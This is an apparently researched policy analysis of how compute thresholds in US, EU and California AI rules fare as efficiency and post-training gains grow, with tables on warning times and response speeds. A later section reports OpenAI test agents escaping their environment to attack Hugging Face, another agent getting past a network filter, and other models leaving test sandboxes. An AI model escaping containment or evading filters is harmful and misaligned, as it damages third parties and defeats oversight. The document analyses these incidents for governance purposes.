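A recent test shows how much the software can matter for a frontier model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a player must work out without instructions. On September 3, 2026, its organiser published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two different "harnesses", the software that connects a model to the games. With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The other harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses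 long histories. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, and the cost of the run fell from about $26,000 to about $19,000. Those two scores come from different effort settings. Comparing scores at the same setting is fairer, and shows a gain of about 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that OpenAI's context management with reasoning effort set to none still beat the standard harness at maximum effort by 34 points.

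It is debatable whether the software added capability or removed a handicap. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) supports the second view. In July, the company had raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games by changing two settings. The official harness then discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history when the history grew too long. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning and lets them keep it in its products. ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a common test for models from different companies, and thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games with it.

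Nobody has tested versions of Astra trained with different amounts of compute, so the comparison cannot yield a compute-equivalent gain. A score of 99.9% also leaves almost no room to measure further gains. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, so the results are weak evidence of whether better software would help as much with a cyberattack or a laboratory procedure. Many early reports also made the mistake of comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness.

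Whichever view is right, an official who saw only the standard result would have underestimated what the model could do in its developer's products. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators use the best improvements available and treat the result as the minimum the model can do.

### Inference compute

A user can also get better answers from an unchanged model by using more compute on each question. The model can reason for longer, or try many times and keep the best attempt. Davidson and colleagues report an example from AlphaCode, a system for programming contests. A version with 300 million parameters and a million attempts per problem did better than one with 9 billion parameters and 1,000 attempts, even though the larger version took about 100 times as much compute to train.

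Generating many attempts works best when there is a way to pick out the right answer. AlphaCode could run its programs on example tests and throw away the ones that failed. A person who wants the best of a million business plans has no such test, and will gain much less from the extra attempts.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers once might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute when it answers. That factor of 100 matches AlphaCode's, but Ansari gives no measurement to support it for general-purpose models, so it is best read as an illustration.

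Providing the extra computation to millions of users is expensive, but a single user can afford it. At two operations per parameter per token, a dense model with 100 billion parameters takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP to produce an answer of 10,000 tokens, and 2 × 10^17 FLOP for 100 attempts. One chip at the speed and utilisation assumed earlier would need about eight minutes for all 100. Training the same model on 33 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 100 million times as much as the 100 attempts. High inference costs might therefore delay a capability's arrival in ordinary products, while someone determined to misuse it could already afford it.

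The US, EU and California rules do not count this use, however large it becomes. The Joint Research Centre, which advises the Commission, discussed the scaling of inference compute in the conclusions of its report on thresholds.

### Proposals to govern what happens after training

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued early that these changes would undermine laws built around large training runs. The "pretraining frontier" is his term for the highest capability that developers can reach through pre-training alone with the resources they have. He expected developers to run short of data. He cited an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of text in the world, while leading models used about 15 trillion. Companies would have to make progress beyond that frontier in other ways, such as having models reason at the time of use.

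Large pre-training runs had suited regulators because they were few, visible and fairly predictable. Caputo expected more companies to develop frontier models, and in more varied ways, once pre-training mattered less. Officials who had relied on knowing the handful of leading developers would then find it harder to decide which models to examine. He also noted that the AI Act regulates "models", although the danger may come from the systems and agents built around them.

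His essay dates from January 2025, and some of its claims have held up better than others. The evidence for a limit on pre-training came largely from press reports of disappointing models, and OpenAI has since reported steep pre-training gains in 2026. The data estimate also left room for much more pre-training, because using 20 times as many tokens would take about 400 times the compute if a developer enlarged the model in proportion. He worried that the EU would have to stretch the term "cumulative" compute to cover reasoning models, and six months later the Commission's guidelines did include reinforcement learning and private synthetic data. His concern about computation at the time of use still applies.

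Caputo recommends more transparency from developers and better-equipped regulators, who would monitor data, inference compute and new algorithms as well as training. New algorithms are the hardest of these to monitor, because a method can exist as a few pages of code. Large-scale inference is more practical to monitor because it needs chips.

Ansari examines 20 ways to govern that use, from monitoring requests to verifying which model a provider is running and blocking some uses. A major provider already has the basic technology for 15 of them in commercial service. Cloud companies could extend identity checks from customers who rent training clusters to customers who run models. This would be harder because training customers are few and sign up for long jobs, while requests to a finished model arrive in enormous numbers, often from other software. Inspecting those requests would also reveal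 far more about people's private lives.

The existing technology works only when the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skills. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside the model, and a person who runs downloaded weights on a home computer avoids the provider's checks. Ansari rates none of the 20 methods as adequate against a state that runs the model itself. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, although a second person rated seven of the methods and gave five of them the same rating.

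Controls on use cannot give warning before training, so Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first filter. To cover the period after testing, Davidson and colleagues propose a safety buffer, meaning that protective measures start before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in as few as 10% of attempts. A buffer gives the developer some protection against improvements nobody has found yet, but its size is a guess until researchers know how much several improvements can add together.

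Thresholds also leave room for developers to arrange their work so that the counted total stays below the line.

### Whether the largest gains still need a large model

Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that later improvements depend on the underlying model. Small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools, and step-by-step reasoning usually helped larger models more. If this pattern holds at the frontier, the most capable system will still be a large pre-trained model with every improvement added, and its developer will already have had to report the training run.

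Chess experiments give some direct support. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) pre-trained models of ten sizes on human games, using 11 compute budgets, and then fine-tuned them on worked solutions to chess puzzles. Among models of the same size, those that were stronger after pre-training remained stronger after fine-tuning. With worked solutions, larger models also found a wider range of correct moves. But the largest budget was 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1/150,000 of the EU's threshold, and chess has a single goal and exact rules.

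GPT-4.5 had a larger base than GPT-5 but did worse at coding and search, which seems to contradict the reply. It had already disappointed before GPT-5 appeared. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. However, GPT-4.5 never received the reasoning training that GPT-5 did. The chess experiments compare models that received the same later training, and their results are consistent with a larger model winning if its developer puts as much effort into improving it.

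Developers often don't apply new methods to their largest models at first. Epoch AI explains that new reasoning methods are easier to scale up on smaller models, which is one reason companies focused for a time on releasing relatively small ones. A large model may well benefit most from a new method in the end, but the new capability may first appear in a model trained with too little compute to give officials much reason to examine it.

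## Lower lines, moving lines and other triggers

Lawmakers have four main ways to keep a rule useful as training gets cheaper and developers add more capability after training. They can lower the compute threshold, tie it to the size of the largest training runs, base the rule on the size of the company, or test what each model can do.

### Anthropic's proposal for 10^25 FLOP

Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked governments to regulate large developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. A lower threshold takes longer to become obsolete. If the compute needed to match a given model falls sixfold each year, other developers could match the earlier run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP while staying below 10^25 FLOP after about 20 months, compared with about five months for California's threshold.

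David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the proposal on November 30. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said the leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Rules meant for those models would therefore also cover smaller companies, which find it harder to absorb the costs.

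This would be a strong objection if the threshold of 10^25 FLOP were the only test. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of that size costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can afford. But Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) adds a size test, under which the rules would apply only to developers with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an AI research and development budget above $1 billion a year. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as covered. EconoTimes' account of the objection does not mention the size test.

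The comparison with 10^27 FLOP is also doubtful, since Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26.

Sacks had made a similar complaint in October about a draft bill that Anthropic was showing to members of Congress. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) attributes the size test to the framework, not to the bill. If the bill omits the test, Sacks is right about it. An omission seems unlikely, because Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the draft a translation of the framework into legislative language, in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does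 Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

Sacks's argument is strongest where he says "eventually", because the framework adjusts the $500 million revenue threshold for inflation but not for the growth of the AI industry. A company with $125 million in AI revenue today would reach $500 million if that revenue quadrupled. The compute threshold will not exempt such a company, because any business with $500 million in AI revenue can afford a $14 million training run. It is also unclear whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's large model "develops" a model requiring more than 10^25 FLOP. The annual review that Anthropic proposes could address both problems, but only if the reviewing agency can change the criteria.

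The size test also has a drawback for safety. A new laboratory could train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, spend $600 million on research in its first year and have almost no revenue. SB 53 would impose only light duties on this laboratory, and Anthropic's framework would not cover it at all.

The framework also doesn't require notice before training. A covered developer would publish a risk report at least every six months and a system card (a document on a model's abilities and risks) when it releases a significantly more capable model. The risk report would cover models the developer offers to outsiders and any much riskier ones it uses internally. Pre-training for the earlier run takes 58 days on 100,000 chips, so a developer could begin and finish it between two reports. An independent evaluator with access to the developer's best models might hear of the run sooner, but the developer wouldn't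 have to announce it. The lower threshold would give early warning only if a law combined it with a duty to report plans, as the EU's does.

### A forecast of how many models will cross

A fixed threshold covers more models each year as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many publicly released models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028.

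| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The first of their three steps is to project the world's total computation for AI, which they expect to grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. This is a weighted average of 3.4, an estimate based on chip supplies and companies' spending, and 6.3, an estimate based on the growth of training compute from 2017 to 2023. They give the lower estimate three times as much weight.

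They then assume that developers will use 40% of this computation to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% for 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to serving customers, experiments and other work.

Finally, the simulation divides the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern in Epoch AI's database of notable models. In 2023 the largest model in the database was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Models that used at least a tenth as much accounted for about 90% of that year's training compute. The simulation draws models at random in each size range until it has used up the compute for that range.

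The forecast has errors in both directions. The database includes only models that are widely used, often cited, expensive or otherwise notable, so it misses some models, especially smaller ones. The count also includes models that developers may never offer in the EU or the US, and image generators that the EU's rules may not cover. The weights in the first step are a matter of judgement.

The number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP may also have grown more slowly than the forecast implies. In July 2026, Mondaq (2026) still put only a handful of models above that threshold, though it cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Developers had meanwhile found that smaller training runs could produce large gains, which a pattern fitted to the years up to 2023 could not reflect.

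Even the low end of the forecast, 103 models above 10^25 FLOP, would strain the EU's AI Office, where 37 officials supervise the most advanced models. Each official would have almost three models to follow, and many of the 103 would be far behind the frontier.

### A threshold relative to the largest run

A law could instead cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning expect this rule to cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35.

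A simplified version of their model shows why the number stays steady. Let M be the compute of the year's largest run and s its share of all the compute used that year to train released models. The total is then M / s. Assume, in line with the historical pattern, that developers spend a tenth of this total on models no larger than M / 10, a hundredth on models no larger than M / 100, and so on. Dividing the compute spent at each size by the size of the model, and adding up the results from M / 10 to M, gives the number of models:

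N = ln(10) / s

M has dropped out of the formula, so N does not grow when all the runs get bigger together. N changes only with the largest run's share of the total. If that share is 16%, N is about 14. At 50%, when one developer dominates, N is about 5, and at 5%, when many companies train on a similar scale, it is about 46.

For a fixed threshold T, the same reasoning gives

N = ln(M / T) / s

Here M remains in the formula. If the largest run grows fourfold each year and s stays at 16%, the number of new models the threshold covers rises by about nine each year. The running total therefore grows faster each year, as in the full forecast.

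A relative threshold keeps the number of covered models steady, which helps an authority plan its staffing. It also keeps the rule focused on the leading developers, who are the most likely to reach a new capability first. If the law requires notice at the planning stage, a relative threshold gives as much warning of a leading developer's training run as a fixed one does.

The weakness is that the threshold rises while the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls. Suppose that a developer first reaches the capability with the largest run so far, and that the threshold is a tenth of that run. If the threshold stays fixed, followers can match the capability below it after ln(10) / ln(g) years, where g is the yearly efficiency factor. If the largest run, and with it the threshold, grows by a factor G each year, the time is shorter:

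t = ln(10) / (ln(g) + ln(G))

The table uses a G of 4, close to the historical growth of frontier training runs.

| Yearly efficiency factor g | Fixed threshold | Threshold at a tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 months | 11 months |
| 6 | 15 months | 9 months |
| 16 | 10 months | 7 months |

If g is 6, the relative threshold stops covering the capability six months sooner. The model is just as dangerous as before, but the rule no longer applies to it because someone else has trained a bigger one. A single very large run could have this effect immediately. If one company trained a model with 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would jump to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a developer planning a run of 10^26 FLOP would no longer have to report it.

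A developer would also need to know the size of the largest training run, which companies usually keep secret. The authority would have to collect figures from companies and publish a threshold, perhaps once a year, so that developers could check it before training. It could also use two thresholds, requiring a short notice above a fixed one and reserving the more expensive duties for models near the frontier. Officials would then still learn about models behind the frontier without having to examine every model in detail.

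### Rules that start with the company

A law can also select developers by their revenue or their spending on AI, as Anthropic's size test does, whatever the size of their next model.

The main advantage of such a rule is that better training methods do not weaken it. A company that learns to train the same model with a tenth of the compute still has the same revenue, and will probably spend the savings on more research. Spending also includes work that compute thresholds leave out. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, counts money spent on AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation". That would include failed experiments and the training of unreleased teacher models. The money counts whether the company's accountants treat it as a running cost or an investment.

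Revenue is a poor guide to danger, however, because a company can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it sells anything. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, made this objection to an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* confirms that the draft added a revenue threshold to the definition of a "frontier developer", which the state laws had not done.

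A spending test covers a well-funded laboratory that has no customers, but a company that uses the same chips to serve customers and run experiments has to decide how much of their cost counts as development. Anthropic's test of revenue "derived" from AI raises a similar problem for a search company, which would have to decide how much of its advertising income comes from AI. Neither test covers a small group that copies a dangerous capability cheaply.

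Illinois, like California, bases duties on both training compute and company revenue. Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations have some duties, and those with revenue above $500 million have heavier ones. According to Mondaq, the heavier duties in Illinois include annual audits by independent third parties from January 2028, which neither California nor New York requires.

California's legislators added the revenue condition to spare smaller start-ups, according to a committee analysis by the California Assembly (2025). They first set it at $100 million and later raised it to $500 million.

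The FRONTIER Act has three levels. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports and report incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the threshold for the middle level at $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. Developers at this level must also register, publish a safety framework and have an annual audit. At the top level, which requires $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, developers must also hire a licensed organisation to assess them continuously. The essay estimates that about five companies are that large.

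The table applies three of these schemes to four imaginary developers.

| Developer | Anthropic's framework | California and Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model 2 × 10^25 FLOP; AI revenue $2 billion | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Largest model 2 × 10^26 FLOP; revenue $20 million; $600 million spent on AI since it was founded this year | Not covered | Lighter duties | Lowest level |
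| Largest model 2 × 10^26 FLOP; AI revenue $2 billion; $3 billion a year spent on AI | Covered | Full duties | Middle level |
| Largest model 2 × 10^25 FLOP; revenue $20 million; $100 million a year spent on AI | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The developer in the first row resembles Anthropic's description of itself as a large company with an efficient model. Only Anthropic's framework covers that developer. The new laboratory in the second row is covered only by the state laws and the FRONTIER Act. A law that applied to any developer meeting either the compute or the size condition would cover both developers. It would still exclude the small firm in the last row if it kept the compute threshold at 10^26.

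An authority can know which companies are large without knowing when one of them will start a training run. But once a company is covered, a law can require it to report every substantial run in advance, including runs far below 10^26 FLOP. The company then has no reason to weaken a model or split up its training to stay under a compute threshold. None of the three schemes in the table requires such reports.

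### Testing capability under Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, has no compute threshold and selects models by their cyberattack and cyberdefence capabilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

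The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model "under development" meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order expressly does not require a licence or permission to develop or release a model.

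A direct test solves several of the problems with compute. It can identify a dangerous model that took little compute to train, and it captures capabilities the developer added through reinforcement learning or distillation. It also excludes large models that are poor at hacking. But this test covers only hacking, so a model could be excellent at designing biological weapons and still fall outside the definition.

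The test also cannot be run until there is a model to examine. The order allows testing of models under development, so officials could examine an unfinished version during training, but only if the developer offered it. A company cannot calculate in advance whether a planned model will cross a classified threshold, so it may not know that it has anything to offer until late in the process.

The length of access was controversial. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some people in the industry wanted 14. The table applies the three periods to the earlier run, with pre-training complete on May 3, 2027, internal use from June 2 and public release on July 2. It assumes trusted partners receive the model on June 17.

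| Longest access | Earliest date for the government | Days before internal use | Days before public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | June 3 | −1 | 29 |
| 30 days | May 18 | 15 | 45 |
| 90 days | March 19 | 75 | 105 |

The signed order gives the government at most 15 days before internal use begins and 45 before release. An authority that needs 90 days to prepare would not be ready by either date. The 90-day period would give officials more time, but it would start on March 19, when the run is only 13 days old and the model is still very incomplete. To give them 90 days with the fully pre-trained model, the developer would have to delay its partners' access until August 1, which may explain why some companies wanted a shorter period.

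The 30 days are counted from a planned release, and a company that keeps a model for its own use doesn't plan one. The order therefore does least about the risks of internal use, such as an agent escaping from a test. Tests can also underestimate what a model can do. GPT-6 Astra's puzzle scores rose sharply with different supporting software, and a cyber test score might be too low for the same reason.

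OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that the industry agree on a limit for pre-training loss, the error a model makes when predicting text. Developers could forecast this loss before training because scaling laws predict it fairly well. IT之家 reported that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in December 2026 with figures for OpenAI's own models. The score in those figures comes from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index.

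| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Reinforcement learning greatly improved o1 and o3 with almost no change in loss. Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI and used his own company's index, but the pattern agrees with Epoch AI's finding about reasoning models. Like a compute threshold, a limit on loss would give early warning, but its main weakness would be that it misses capability gains from reinforcement learning.

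Kaplan would combine capability benchmarks with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. He also suggests that developers wait before using a new model internally to build its successor. The wait would provide the lead time that a capability test otherwise lacks. If the law required a 90-day wait after a worrying result, an authority that needed 90 days to prepare would be ready for the harms of internal use, however fast the training had been, but the developer would be delayed by three months.

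### Who can change a threshold

Any of these rules will need adjusting, and the people who can do it differ from law to law.

| Rule | Who can change the threshold | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, by delegated act | Without a new law, but the figure had not changed by July 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology | Normally from the following January |
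| FRONTIER Act (bill) | A federal regulator | After a rulemaking process |
| Executive Order 14409 | Director of the NSA, after consulting other officials | The order sets no waiting period |

California chose the slow method deliberately. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly, and asked for annual recommendations instead. A lower threshold recommended in January 2027 would normally take effect a year later at the earliest. If the efficiency factor is 6, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen to a sixth by then. The department would therefore have to recommend a threshold for the models it expects in 2028.

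A federal regulator could act sooner, though rulemaking also takes time. The reporting rule that BIS proposed in September 2024 was still not final 131 days later, when Trump revoked the executive order it was based on. Some critics of the FRONTIER Act object to letting a regulator change the thresholds, because a hostile official could lower them until they covered developers of open models. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi describes this objection and rejects it, arguing that a bill that could never restrict open models could not deal with catastrophic risks.

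Anthropic's own documents differ on agency rulemaking. The framework recommends a review at least once a year and says that agency rules could help keep the guidance up to date, with safeguards against abuse. The lawyer Charlie Bullock, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, says rulemaking is "almost nonexistent" in the draft bill. He says this may be because a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily misuse such powers. If Congress passed the bill in that form, changing the threshold would probably take another act of Congress.

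The NSA director can move the cyber threshold fastest, since the order requires neither a vote nor public comment. This matters less than it would under a mandatory law, because developers take part voluntarily. If Congress made the scheme compulsory and kept the threshold secret, a company could come under the rules partway through a training run without knowing it.

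## How much warning each rule gives

The rules described so far differ in when an authority hears of a new model, what it learns and what it can do next. The table compares the rules as they stood in December 2026. The third column gives the earliest and latest times the authority could hear of the model.

| Rule | Trigger | When the authority hears | What it learns | What it may then do | Status |
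|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting rule, proposed 2024 | Planned or actual run above 10^26 operations | Six months before the start, to three months after it | Training plans; security and test results on request | Ask questions, but not stop the run | Never final; order revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Provider knows that a model will pass, or has passed, 10^25 FLOP | When the developer settles the plan, to two weeks after the crossing | A compute estimate and the method behind it | Demand information, test the model, request safety measures, restrict or withdraw the model | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
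| California's SB 1047 | Start of a run above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Before a company's first covered run; for later runs, perhaps not until release | A safety protocol, without the run's size or date | Ask a court for an order | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Start of a run meant to pass 10^26 operations; release | Shortly before internal use, to release day | Summaries of risk from internal use; a transparency report | Seek fines | In force since January 2026 |
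| Executive Order 14409 | Advanced cyber capability | During training, to never | The model itself | Test it and help choose its first outside users | In force, but voluntary |
| California's November 2026 recommendations | Being a large developer | During training, to 48 hours after an incident comes to light | Evaluators' full findings | Order a shutdown; cap AI research done by AI | Not law |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Run above 10^22 FLOP | Before the start, unless the developer hides the run | Compute estimate, code and data | Refuse, change or pause the run | Draft |

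For the earlier run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips, which the developer plans 60 days ahead, the longest possible warning before internal use is 147 days under the proposed US rule, 134 days under the AI Act, 15 days under Executive Order 14409 and one day under SB 53. An authority that needs 90 days to prepare could be ready only under the first two, and whether it would be ready depends on the reporting calendar in the US and on an early compute estimate in the EU.

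The earliest reports contain the least information. The European Commission may receive a single number more than four months before anyone uses the model. Officials taking part in the voluntary US scheme can examine the model, but only two weeks before it is used. No rule in force guarantees both early notice and access to the model.

### How long the stages last

Companies seldom publish the dates of their training runs, so the evidence on stage lengths is patchy. Epoch AI collected training times for 38 large language models released after 2020, each among the five largest when it was released. Training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer once they reach about nine months, because longer runs would not be worthwhile.

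The reason is that a developer largely commits to its methods and chips when the run starts. If it waits, it can use better ones, but it has less time left before its planned release. Suppose methods improve by a factor of a each year and chips, for the same money, by a factor of h. The most productive length for a run, in years, is then

L = 1 / ln(a × h)

With Epoch AI's figures of 3 for methods and 1.35 for chips, the limit L is 0.72 years, or 8.6 months. The uncertainty in those figures gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Developers can also add new chips during a run, which weakens the chip factor. Without that factor, L would be about 11 months.

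Epoch AI's central estimate is that frontier runs will reach the limit in May 2027. At the same growth rate, runs would last about seven and a half months in December 2026, much longer than the 58-day run in the examples. If a developer on that trend gave notice on the first day of training, and internal use again began a month after training, an authority would have more than eight months' warning before internal use.

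Planning on eight months of warning would be risky. Epoch AI notes that developers could respond to the limit by training on more chips, and a developer with a larger cluster can finish the same run sooner. The limit also falls when methods improve faster, to 5.7 months at a factor of 6 a year and 3.9 months at a factor of 16. Faster progress therefore shortens the warning of a particular run, and it also brings capabilities below the threshold sooner.

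The best-known interval between internal use and release is GPT-4's six months, which ended in March 2023. A more recent case is Anthropic's Mythos. Around the start of April 2026, the blogger Zvi reported in *AI #162* that a leak had revealed the model, which Anthropic was keeping internal. About ten weeks later, *AI #172* covered the release of Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model open to the public.

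The real interval was longer than ten weeks, because Mythos existed before the leak. But Fable 5 may differ from the leaked version, so the dates show how long Anthropic had this class of model to itself, not how long it tested one finished model. Internal use can also begin before training ends, as it did with Claude Opus 4.6.

### Harm that comes from testing

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to July 11–13. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

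The harm came from the developer's own testing, with no customer misuse. Developers normally run such tests before release, so a transparency report due on release day would usually come too late to warn of such an accident. California's incident-reporting rule did not help either. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the cyberattacks in November, four months after they happened, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

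Other models have escaped too. Governor Newsom's announcement, which Random Lengths News reproduces, mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models left their test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. It doesn't list them, and Newsom cited them to argue for his own plan, so the number is only a rough guide.

If testing can cause harm, the lead time ends when testing begins. In the earlier example, pre-training ends on May 3, 2027, and internal use starts on June 2. Suppose the developer gives the model tools and starts testing it on May 4. A notice sent to the European Commission on January 19 leaves 105 days instead of 134, which is still enough for an authority that needs 90. A notice due on March 23, two weeks after the run crosses the threshold, leaves only 42 days. Under Executive Order 14409, the government could first see the model on May 18, after two weeks of testing.

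An early notice would also need to include more than a compute estimate, which doesn't show whether an agent can reach the internet from its test environment. Belfield's list of items to report includes security measures and evaluation plans, which would at least give officials a reason to ask about internet access.

### What an authority can do in a few months

The next table sets out how long some responses have actually taken.

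| Response | Case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Halt a released model under an existing power | White House and Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | A few days after release |
| Hold back a training run after an incident | OpenAI, July to August 2026 | 39 days from tracing the attack to lifting the hold |
| Write recommendations for new laws | California, September to November 2026 | 59 days |
| Send developers a first survey | US Department of Commerce, after the 2023 order | 88 days |
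| Bring a signed law into force | SB 53 | 94 days |
| Write a federal reporting rule | US Department of Commerce, after the 2023 order | Not final after 448 days |
| Go from a first bill to a law in force | SB 1047, then SB 53 | Almost two years |

The fastest response relied on a power the government already had and involved no compute notice. Zvi recounts in *AI #173* that the White House imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:23 p.m. on a Friday, and Anthropic had to shut both down. Amazon had told officials about a way around Fable's safeguards. The government responded very quickly, but it heard of the problem only after the public had the model.

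OpenAI's case shows that a developer can hold back a run for several weeks while it works on safeguards. But about three weeks after the 39-day hold ended, an agent in another run got past a network filter, so the hold was evidently not long enough to find every weakness.

It is harder to establish how long a government needs to evaluate a model. Executive Order 14409 allows up to 30 days of access, but that limit came from a negotiation, not from measuring how long the work takes. Zvi reports that the US government has told its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop publishing evaluations, so evidence may become scarcer. If about a month is enough, an early notice leaves ample time for testing. Belfield thinks knowing when training will end could even speed up the evaluation.

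The time needed to put security measures in place varies too much for a single estimate. Engineers can change a network filter in days. The research organisation RAND defines five levels of security for AI companies, and Belfield describes the highest as technically and organisationally difficult. A company would have to vet more of its staff and restrict access to hardware and software. Belfield gives no timetable, but a company that began this work when it reported a run would be unlikely to finish before the run ended, so an authority that wants the highest level of security has to ask for it well before the company reports a run.

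A few months' warning is too little time for a new law to take effect. California's agencies had 59 days for the advice alone, according to the deadline CalMatters reported. A law passed through the ordinary process after that advice would take effect nearly 18 months after the attack on Hugging Face. The previous attempt took almost two years, from the introduction of SB 1047 until SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the dates in Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

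Wiblin argues that any measure to slow AI systems' work on their own successors has to be in place within three to nine months. His forecast may be too early, but even with twice as long, a legislature could easily miss the deadline if it waited for a worrying notice before it started writing the law. It would have to give officials the powers beforehand, so that they could act when they received such a notice.

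### One run and one capability

A notice concerns one developer's training run. Officials may also want to know when a capability will be available to anyone, including developers who don't have to report. That depends on how long the threshold continues to cover models with that capability.

Suppose a capability first needs ten times the threshold, and the compute required falls to a third each year. The earlier formula gives the threshold a life of 2.1 years for this capability. Now add improvements after training that use no counted compute, such as better tools or longer reasoning, with a compute-equivalent gain of k. Other developers then need k times less counted compute:

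t = ln(C0 / (k × T)) / ln(g)

With C0 = 10T, g = 3 and k = 5, t = ln(2) / ln(3), or about 0.6 years. The threshold stops covering new models with the capability after less than eight months.

This result assumes that the threshold stays fixed, that efficiency improves at a steady rate, and that other developers can use the later improvements immediately. It also assumes that those improvements work for the capability in question, but most of the evidence about them comes from benchmarks, not from dangerous tasks. Finally, the two factors must not count the same progress twice. Using a g of 3 avoids most of this overlap because it is close to the older estimate for pre-training alone. The higher estimates of g partly reflect post-training, so combining them with a large k may exaggerate the effect.

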